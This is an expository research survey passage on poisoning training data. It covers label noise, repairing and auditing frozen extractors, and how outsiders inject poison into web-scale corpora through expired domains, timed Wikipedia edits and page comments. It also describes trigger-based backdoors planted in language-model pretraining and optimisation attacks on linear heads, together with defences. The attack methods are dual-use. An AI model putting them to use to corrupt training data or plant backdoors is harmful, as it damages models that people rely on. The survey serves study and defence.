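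One reason random errors do less damage than an attack is that they are scattered, while an attacker chooses changes that reinforce each other. With 30% random label noise on ImageNet, 70% of the images in a class keep the right label and each of the 999 wrong labels gets about 0.03% of them, so the right label is still about 2,300 times more common than any single wrong one.

Random and optimised corruption also have opposite effects on the training loss. A random wrong label raises it because the network has to memorise the image as an exception, whereas a planted shortcut lowers it by making the training task easier.

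How much augmentation disrupts sensor noise is left to chance, whereas an attacker optimises noise to survive augmentation. The theorem of Van Assel and colleagues doesn't cover optimised noise, but it helps explain why a faint pattern can do more damage than much stronger random noise.

The effect of even accidental errors depends on how they are distributed. Ru and colleagues also added 5% noise whose tokens came from a narrow part of the vocabulary. Average linear probe accuracy fell to 69.8%, compared with 71.1% for 5% of ordinary random tokens. The model with the narrower noise had the lower loss on clean text, so the loss did not reveal its weaker probe accuracy. The difference almost disappeared with a small neural network as the head, which suggests that the information was still in the features but harder for a linear head to use. In the image experiments, Chen and colleagues confined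 label errors to the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-100. Performance on downstream tasks involving those classes began to deteriorate at lower noise levels than performance on unrelated tasks.

### Repairing an extractor from outside

Someone who downloads an extractor, or pays to use one through an interface, usually cannot pre-train it again. Chen and colleagues designed NMTune, short for Noisy Model Tuning, for this situation. It needs only the features F that the extractor outputs and the labelled data of the downstream task. A small two-layer network turns F into new features Z, and a classifier trains on Z. The total loss is

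$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+0.01\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COV}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVD}}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\Big\|\frac{F}{\|F\|}-\frac{Z}{\|Z\|}\Big\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COV}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\ne j}C(Z)_{ij}^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVD}}=-\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ keeps the new features close to the old ones so that the small network does not discard what the extractor learned.

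$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COV}}$ uses the features' covariance matrix C(Z) to penalise correlations between them. For example, if two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so 90% of the variation lies along one direction. If they were uncorrelated, both eigenvalues would be 1. Removing correlations therefore spreads the variation more evenly across directions, which tends to raise SVE.

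Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ increases the strongest pattern's share, which lowers LSVR. This works against the covariance term, and the two must be balanced to get a good result. For the clean ImageNet extractor, using $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ alone lowered average in-domain accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%, while adding it to the other two terms raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.1%.

The table gives average accuracy on the 14 in-domain datasets. The comparison head is the same small network without the three penalties.

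| Pre-training data | Noise | Small network only | NMTune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0% | 73.96 | 75.06 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5% | 73.97 | 74.87 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | 10% | 73.13 | 74.27 | 1.14 |
| YFCC15M | 0% | 66.11 | 67.34 | 1.23 |
| YFCC15M | 5% | 66.19 | 67.44 | 1.25 |
| YFCC15M | 10% | 65.93 | 66.95 | 1.02 |

NMTune adds about a point of accuracy whether or not the upstream labels were clean. With ImageNet, the gap between the clean extractor and the one with 10% noise is 0.8 points both before and after NMTune. With YFCC15M, it grows from 0.2 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues say NMTune corrects the effect of noise because it makes the clean extractor the best one again. In these figures, it does so for ImageNet, by 0.2 points, but not for YFCC15M. In-domain, NMTune looks more like a generally better head than a repair of damage caused by noise. Out-of-domain,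 they found that NMTune narrowed the gap between the clean extractors and those with 5% noise, especially for extractors pretrained on captions.

NMTune also improved widely used extractors trained on imperfect web data. On a vision transformer trained on two billion image-caption pairs, it raised average accuracy over a linear probe from 86.9% to 88.6% in-domain and from 66.9% to 70.5% out-of-domain. No error-free version of that extractor exists, so it is unclear whether the gain came from removing the effects of noise. On a text extractor that OpenAI offered only through an interface, NMTune raised the average on a set of language tasks from 57.0 to 66.0, but the small network without penalties reached 63.9.

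The method takes little compute. Training for all 14 datasets took 8.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.0 hours for linear probes. But on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, it did worse than a linear probe for four of the five large vision extractors. It also fell behind when more than about 40% of the downstream labels were wrong.

Ru and colleagues proposed another repair for frozen extractors. They add slight Gaussian noise to each stored feature vector t to get $\hat t$, then penalise the difference between the head's average gradients on the original and noisy features:

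$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gm}}=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(g_\theta(t),y)-\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(g_\theta(\hat t),y)\,\big\|$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the head, y the label and ℓ the classification loss. A head with a small penalty is not very sensitive to small errors in the features. Average linear-probe accuracy on 14 image datasets rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points for five large extractors. For GPT-2, the gain was 0.7 points after clean pre-training but only 0.2 after pre-training with 20% noise. As with NMTune, the benefit did not depend on noise in the pre-training data.

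Methods of this kind work only from the features that the extractor outputs, so they cannot restore information that the extractor has lost. They suit mild damage, where most of the information survives in a form that is hard to use. Neither group tested them on an extractor ruined by Contrastive Poisoning. Stronger remedies act during pre-training, and only the provider can use them. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes one for language models, a short stage of training on artificial sequences before the main pre-training.

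### Checking an extractor before using it

What a buyer can check depends on what the supplier shares. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, developed an audit for trained classifiers that come with their training data. A network that has trained for long enough predicts even its wrong labels, so its loss no longer reveals them. The audit uses gradients instead. For each example, it computes how the loss would change with each of a chosen set of weights, then keeps only the relative sizes:

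$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient for example $i$ with label $y$. Fitting a label shrinks the whole gradient but largely preserves its pattern, which depends on both the image and the label. A cat labelled as a dog has a pattern unlike that of a typical cat or a typical dog. The auditor relabels each example as the class with the closest average pattern, and flags it if its new pattern fits the new class better than its old pattern fit the old class.

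On a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators mislabeled 40% of the images, the audit found 72% of the errors in a small vision transformer's training set, and 97% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. Across 22 settings with noisy labels, retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points. For a ten-class dataset, the supplier can keep the images and send the auditor 24 numbers per example, but the auditor then has to trust those numbers. The audit looks only for labels that don't match their images, and Contrastive Poisoning changes no labels.

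Most existing checks that work without the training data look for backdoors or other poisoning rather than low quality. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), an auditor with only the model and a small set of clean examples fine-tunes the model lightly to find out whether it contains a backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for poison that affects one unknown task in a fine-tuned language model. Among the earlier methods it surveys, those that pick out suspicious examples need the training data, while those that work on a released model either classify whether it is poisoned or reconstruct a trigger.

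To detect a general loss of accuracy, the user can run a linear probe on trusted data, as a provider would, and compare several extractors from independent sources. The results of Chen and colleagues imply that the test set should include images from other cameras, places or styles, since in-domain accuracy may not drop when an extractor is damaged and can even improve. SVE and LSVR are easy to compute from the same features, but they are hard to interpret on their own because their values depend on the network and the dataset, and a user rarely has a clean copy of the same extractor for comparison.

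## Whether web-scale pretraining can be degraded

The image attacks described earlier did serious damage only when most or all of the upstream data was poisoned. An outsider who publishes poison on the web might control a thousandth of a training corpus, or far less. Experiments with language models show that poisoning such a small share can plant a backdoor, but they do not show that it lowers a model's quality in ordinary use. All the attacks in this section poison upstream data, and most of the experiments evaluate a model's text directly instead of using a linear probe.

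### How an outsider gets content into a public dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two attacks. The first relies on many image datasets being only lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses, while the captions stay the same. Controlling at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

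The second way in is a well-timed edit to Wikipedia. Developers train on official snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot process reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently. The process copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict the copying time of article i from the previous snapshot:

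$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the published start time of the new snapshot, and the other two terms are the time the article was copied in the previous snapshot and that snapshot's start time. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues used the speed at which editors undo changes to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, if rate limits and account bans did not interfere.

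In a test using bought images, replacing 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a CLIP model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. The attack was targeted, and the test did not measure general accuracy.

Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one byte of a file changes, and the most popular download tool can check them. However, strict checking also rejects many images that have probably just been resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images listed in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

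Wikipedia also makes up less of some newer corpora. It supplied 4.3% of the pre-training data for the original OLMo language models, so the timed-edit attack could have reached about 0.27% of that corpus. In Dolma 3, a newer corpus for the same family of models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, so poisoning 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the corpus.

### Gibberish after a trigger

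Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pre-trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In their denial-of-service attack, the poisoned documents imitated chats in which a user's message contained a trigger string and the reply was random characters. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with two more stages of training on clean data, one on example conversations and one on preferred answers.

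With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. In repeat experiments with smaller shares, the effect clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on the same measure of gibberish.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated this attack and another that makes a model repeat its prompt. They ran ten experiments at once while training OLMo-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The poison took up 235 million tokens, about 0.11% of the data. All ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the data and had minimal effect on the overall performance of the main 1.5-billion-parameter model. Much of that 1.8% was harmless text, so the result doesn't show that a model can tolerate the same share of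 damaging text.

The success of a backdoor may depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more clean data for larger models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack worked on every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

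The models in this experiment had no chatbot training after the poisoning, so the result does not show that 250 poisoned documents would affect a finished product. In a related experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the finding concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately planted harmless language-switching triggers during pre-training, and all three model sizes learned them.

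### Why a backdoor needs so little data

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger. This probably helps explain why adding clean data barely weakens the attack. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples. But as with images, an attacker who wants to lower general quality has to outweigh the clean data, so the denial-of-service results do not show that 0.001% of poisoned data, or 250 documents, could degrade every use of a model.

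Zhang, Rando and colleagues achieved one effect without a trigger. By poisoning 0.1% of the data, they made models favour one product over another or give a false answer to a factual comparison. This affected anyone who asked about the chosen pairs, but each pair needed its own poisoned examples. Damaging a model on every subject this way would require poisoned examples for each subject.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general degradation directly. They corrupted a controlled share ε of the pre-training tokens for OLMo-style models and compared each model with a clean one that had the same architecture and training schedule. They calculated the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means that a model predicts the text less well. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies in order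 to see overall degradation.

They first worked out what a smooth training problem would predict. Let $\theta_0$ be the best weights for clean data, and let g be the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean data's gradient at those weights. H and G are the curvatures of the clean training loss and the clean test loss. For small ε,

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad \mathcal R(\theta_\varepsilon)-\mathcal R(\theta_0)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

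The weights shift in proportion to ε, but the test loss $\mathcal R$ is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows only with ε². A tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The curvatures also suggest how backdoors avoid this limit. If some changes to the weights matter only after a trigger, training on clean text does little to counteract them, and the weights can move far in those directions with little effect on ordinary performance.

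The real training runs did not follow the square law. The rise in perplexity was closer to $C\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent a that varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain how such an exponent can arise when rare examples carry much of the useful information. Suppose a learner limits the influence of extreme examples with a cutoff τ. The limit loses information and causes an error of about $\tau^{-\beta}$, while a higher cutoff lets the poison cause an error of about $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two balance when $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Since the loss grows with the square of the error, the damage is then proportional to

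$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

In a simplified regression model, the exponent relating damage to the poisoned share can be calculated exactly. If the chance of an example larger than t is $t^{-q}$, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful relative to parameters, and q/(q + 2) when parameters and data grow in proportion. For q = 3, these are 1.33 and 0.6. Cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.001% would reduce the damage 10,000-fold in the first case but only about 63-fold in the second. Under the square law, the damage would fall a million-fold.

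The exponent therefore matters greatly for an outsider who controls a tiny share of the data, and these results do not establish its value for large language models. The link between the regression model and real pre-training is a hypothesis. In the training runs, C and a both rose with model size, and these changes have opposite effects on the damage when ε is small. A power law implies that some damage remains at any share, but it may be too small to notice. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments, random tokens made up a fifth of the data without lowering average linear-probe accuracy. Fluent text designed to cause broad damage could be worse than random corruption, but neither experiment tested such text.

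### Poison in public comments

An outsider doesn't have to own a website or edit Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison posted in the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They inserted it into stored copies of real pages, so no live site was affected, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of three probabilities:

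$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

The 0.13% rate is the product of the share of pages with comments, the chance that text extraction keeps the comment, and the chance that the page passes the filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

This estimate is probably generous. Only about 23% of the pages that had comments let people post without an account, and counting only those pages would lower the rate to about 0.03%. The comments also averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough to create a backdoor. Because the comments are so short, poisoning 0.13% of documents would poison a much smaller share of the text.

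To test the effect on models, Graf and colleagues added text to the pre-training data that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then tuned them on clean instructions and conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often each poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

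| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning | Effect kept | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

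With 0.1% poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the poison had no speaker labels and looked more like an ordinary comment, the effect on the two largest models almost disappeared. The test used only 20 held-out items for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little.

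Before tuning, 0.001% of poison had more effect on larger models. This fits the near-constant-number result, because the larger models trained on more data, so the same percentage contained more poison, about 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. The experiment measured a preference between companies, not general quality. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends this research from what chatbots write to what AI agents do, but it too concerns backdoors.

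### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Some people are already trying to damage models in general. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage AI companies' models through the text their crawlers collect. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to a service that generates faulty text and code. A source quoted in the report said the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

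In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found errors in 68%, such as false facts, misused functions and broken logic. They also searched for the output of this and similar tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training datasets. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three sites. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, while 495 came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and 55 from a similar tarpit on a blogger's site.

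The tools' developers ran all three sites themselves. One independent site that used Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive. A Nepenthes page from early 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a pre-training dataset. These findings show that the campaigns can get text into the supply of training data, but not that they have made any model worse. AI companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but the companies do not publish what their crawlers store.

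The 14 Poison Fountain documents are far fewer than the 250 used to plant a backdoor. The backdoor figure is also not a suitable benchmark for them, because their errors cover many subjects and share no trigger, so they have to compete with correct text on each subject.

### Filtering by content and by source

Ordinary quality filters are poor at detecting fluent errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. These filters mainly check a document's form. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. The StarCoder2 filters process code from public repositories, so an attacker would first have to upload the poison there.

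Gibberish is easier to remove from training data than plausible claims are. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect that filters for improbable text could catch some denial-of-service poison. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in 1.2% of poisoned documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

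Developers can also filter data by its provenance, the record of where it came from and who could change it. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. Carlini and colleagues propose holding back each Wikipedia snapshot while trusted editors correct it. They estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

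A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone listed it, but the file may have been poisoned from the start. The open web has no trusted original to compare against. A strict rule against pages with comments would also discard a lot of good text.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

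## Poisoning the linear head when the extractor is sound

Even when the extractor is sound, the system can be vulnerable because the head learns from labelled data that an attacker may be able to tamper with. Lu and colleagues ask whether someone can poison a downstream task by adding a few examples to this data while the extractor stays fixed. Much of the evidence comes from linear classifiers trained directly on pixels or text, which are in effect heads without an extractor. With 3% poison, the best known attacks add less than 4 percentage points of error on some datasets and more than 30 on others. The difference depends mainly on how well the clean data separate the classes and how extreme the poison can be.

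### Why plain gradient ascent fails

The attacker moves first and the victim responds, so the attacker has to anticipate the training. Let μ be the clean training data, ν the poison, $\tilde\mu$ a clean validation set and ω the weights of the head. The attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\nu\in\Gamma}\; l\big(f(\tilde\mu);\,\omega_*\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \omega_*\in\arg\min_{\omega}\; l\big(f(\mu)+f(\nu);\,\omega\big)$$

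Γ is the set of poison the attacker may use, and the plus sign pools the two sets of features. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for poison that maximizes the trained head's loss on clean images, and the right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training.

Poisoned images raise the validation loss only by changing the head the victim trains. The loss isn't computed on the poisoned images, so if the head's weights are held fixed, the loss's gradient with respect to those images is zero. Gradient ascent would then leave the images unchanged.

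An attacker can avoid the difficulty by maximising the victim's own training loss, which does include the poisoned examples. This loss is only loosely related to test accuracy, because the poisoned examples may account for most of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested such an attack with 3% poison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, by 2.6 points, but slightly raised that of a small convolutional network.

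### Estimating how the head will respond

Total gradient descent ascent keeps the two-level problem and estimates how the trained head would move if the poison changed. Write $l_1$ for the validation loss and $l_2$ for the training loss. At the victim's optimum, the gradient of $l_2$ with respect to ω is zero. After a small change to the poison it must be zero again, and this requirement determines how ω moves. The chain rule then gives the effect on the validation loss:

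$$D_\nu l_1=-\,\nabla_{\omega\nu}l_2\,\cdot\,\big(\nabla_{\omega\omega}l_2\big)^{-1}\cdot\,\nabla_\omega l_1$$

From right to left, the factors measure how the validation loss depends on the weights, how easily the weights move, and how each poisoned example affects the training gradient. The middle factor is the inverse of the training loss's curvature, so where that loss is nearly flat, a small change in the gradient from the poison moves the weights a long way.

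For a ten-class head on ResNet-50 features, the curvature matrix has about 420 million entries. The attacker avoids inverting it by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves the same equation using only matrix-vector products. Software can compute these products without building the matrix. The attacker alternates between an ascent step on the poison and descent steps on the head. In their 2022 experiments, Lu and colleagues took 20 descent steps for every ascent step to imitate a victim who trains to convergence.

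They also trained a network to turn clean images and their labels into poison, so the running time no longer grew with the number of poisoned images. With 3% poison, the attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST from 92.4% to 89.6% in 1.1 hours, while an older attack took 27 hours to lower it by slightly less.

### Choosing a bad head first

A different strategy is to decide which bad head the victim should end up with, then look for poison that produces it. Parameter corruption supplies the target. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much harm a small change to a trained network's weights can do. If the total change may have length r, the most harmful direction is approximately that of the loss gradient g:

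$$\hat\omega=\omega+r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Moving the weights a distance r along the loss gradient g raises the loss by about r‖g‖. A random change of the same length is nearly perpendicular to the gradient when there are many weights, so its expected effect is of order r². In an ImageNet classifier, changing every weight by 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of that size had almost no effect.

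An attacker who can only add data can't overwrite the victim's weights. Gradient cancelling, from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, looks for data that would lead training to the corrupted head $\hat\omega$. Let g(μ) and g(ν) be the average gradients of the training loss at $\hat\omega$ over the clean and poisoned examples. The attacker solves

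$$\min_{\nu\in\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\,g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\,g(\nu)\,\big\|^2$$

If the minimum is zero, the gradient from the poison cancels the gradient from the clean data at $\hat\omega$, so training that reaches $\hat\omega$ stays there. The attacker starts from copies of clean examples, keeps their labels and changes their contents by small gradient steps. After each step, the attacker moves any example that has left the permitted set Γ back into it. Because $\hat\omega$ is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain during the search. The method refines the KKT attack of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

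Freezing the extractor helps this attacker because the usual training loss of a linear head is convex, so any head with zero gradient minimizes it. In a deep network, a zero gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that training will end there.

### A head with one weight

A small example shows why the permitted size of the poison matters so much. Suppose the head has a single weight ω and no bias, and let t be an example's label, +1 or −1, times its feature. The head classifies the example correctly when ωt is positive. The logistic loss and its gradient are

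$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-\omega t}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\omega}=\frac{-t}{1+e^{\omega t}}$$

There are 100 clean points, all with t = 1. The attacker wants ω = 0, a head that gives every input a score of 0.5. At ω = 0 each point's gradient is −t/2, so the clean points contribute −50 in total. The poisoned points have to contribute +50, so their t values must sum to −100. Three poisoned points would each need a t of about −33, whereas 100 would each need only −1.

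Now suppose the attacker has three points but cannot go beyond t = −1. The gradients balance when

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{\omega}}=\frac{3\,e^{\omega}}{1+e^{\omega}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega=\log\frac{100}{3}\approx3.5$$

The poison changes the head's weight, which would otherwise keep growing as long as training continued. But the weight is still positive, so the head classifies every clean point correctly.

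| Poisoned points | t of each poisoned point | Trained weight | Result for the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 3.5 | all correct |
| 100 | −1 | 0 | all undecided |
| 3 | about −33 | 0 | all undecided |
| 3 | about −42 | −0.01 | all wrong |

The total derivative also works in this example. For three points at −1, it predicts that moving them all to −1.1 will lower the weight by 0.110. Solving the equation again gives a fall of 0.105. Such small steps are useful only if the attacker can keep taking them, and a bound at −1 prevents even the first step.

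### How much poison a given head requires

Lu and colleagues derived in 2023 how much poison a particular target requires, even if the poison can be arbitrarily extreme. Consider only the part of each gradient that lies along the target $\hat\omega$. For an example with $m=y\,\hat\omega^{\top}x$, that part is $-m/(1+e^m)$. It can be as large as the attacker likes, but never falls below −0.28, the value at m ≈ 1.28. At a bad head, the clean data usually give a positive average, which the poison has to offset with negative values. So the poisoning fraction must be at least

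$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\hat\omega,\,g(\mu)\rangle}{0.28},\;0\right\}$$

The limit exists because the logistic loss has almost no gradient on an example that the head already fits confidently, so making such an example more extreme doesn't help keep the head at the attacker's target. Squared error has no such limit. If the features are unbounded, any positive fraction of poison can move a head trained with squared error to any target.

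In the one-weight example, a target weight of −1 gives τ ≈ 2.6, so the attacker would need about 263 poisoned points to outweigh 100 clean ones. But the last row of the table shows that three extreme points can push the weight to −0.01, which also misclassifies everything. Shrinking all of a head's weights by the same factor lowers τ but leaves the predictions unchanged. The threshold therefore limits which heads an attacker can produce, but an amount of poison below it can still reduce accuracy.

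Results for logistic regression on MNIST illustrate the difference. The target head's accuracy was 21.5%, a drop of 70.9 points from the clean head's 92.4%. Its τ was 1.15 by the formula above, and about a quarter of that by a weaker formula for ten classes. A poison fraction of 0.1 was enough to cause most of this drop. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | Fraction 0.03 | Fraction 0.1 | Fraction 1 |
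|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient descent ascent | 2.8 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Gradient cancelling | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Gradient cancelling, values clipped to the clean range | 11.3 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| The clipped attack after the Sever defence | 9.7 | 25.5 | 27.9 |

Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data cut the damage by at least half, as the one-weight example would suggest. On frozen image extractors, requiring the poisoned images to look natural weakened gradient cancelling far more. The Sever defence, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, recovered 2 to 10 points against unclipped poison but less than 2 against clipped poison, because clipping leaves few outliers for it to detect.

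Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains many classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combines their predictions by vote. With 3,000 classifiers and a poisoning fraction of 0.008, it cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 4.2, but it lowered accuracy without an attack from 92.4% to 90.0%.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

An attack may fail simply because it is weak. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for properties of the data that limit every possible attack.

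A simple case has an exact solution. Each example has one feature, and the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with means $\gamma_1<\gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation σ. The poison must lie between −u and u. The classifier has a weight of 1 or −1 and a free bias, and trains with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y(wx+b))$, which is zero for points far enough on the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for others. The most harmful poison places positively labeled points at −u and negatively labeled points at u.

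One possible outcome is that the weight flips from 1 to −1, so that the classifier gets most points wrong. This is easier with a large u, because distant poison makes the correct weight very costly. Otherwise the poison only shifts the boundary by some distance s, and the error is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2+2s}{2\sigma}\Big)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2-2s}{2\sigma}\Big)$$

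where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are two standard deviations apart, a shift of one standard deviation raises the error from 15.9% to 26.1%. If they are six apart, the same shift raises it only from 0.1% to 1.1%, because few clean points lie near the boundary. Wide separation also makes the weight harder to flip.

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error after the best possible attack:

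$$\mathrm{Risk}(h_p^*)\;\le\;L(h_c;\mu_c)+\epsilon\,\ell_M\big(\mathrm{Size}_{w_c}(\mathcal C)\big)$$

Here $h_c$ is the classifier trained on clean data, $L(h_c;\mu_c)$ is its average loss on clean data, and ε is the poisoning fraction. $\mathrm{Size}_{w_c}(\mathcal C)$ is the width of the permitted poison set along the clean classifier's weights $w_c$. The function $\ell_M$ gives the loss for a point that is on the wrong side of the boundary by that width.

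The proof relies on the victim choosing the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned classifier's total loss can't exceed the clean classifier's on the same mixture. The clean classifier's total loss is small if the classes are well separated and no single poisoned point can add a large loss. With the hinge loss, a poisoned point can add at most $\ell_M(v)=1+v$ for positive $v$. If the clean loss is 0.05 and $v=4$, then 3% poison can raise the error to at most 20%. If $v=40$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

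Suya and colleagues then ran four leading attacks with 3% poison on linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, and kept the best result for each dataset. In the table, separation is the distance between the class averages along the clean classifier's weights. The last two columns show this distance divided by the spread within the classes and by the size of the permitted poison set, respectively.

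| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
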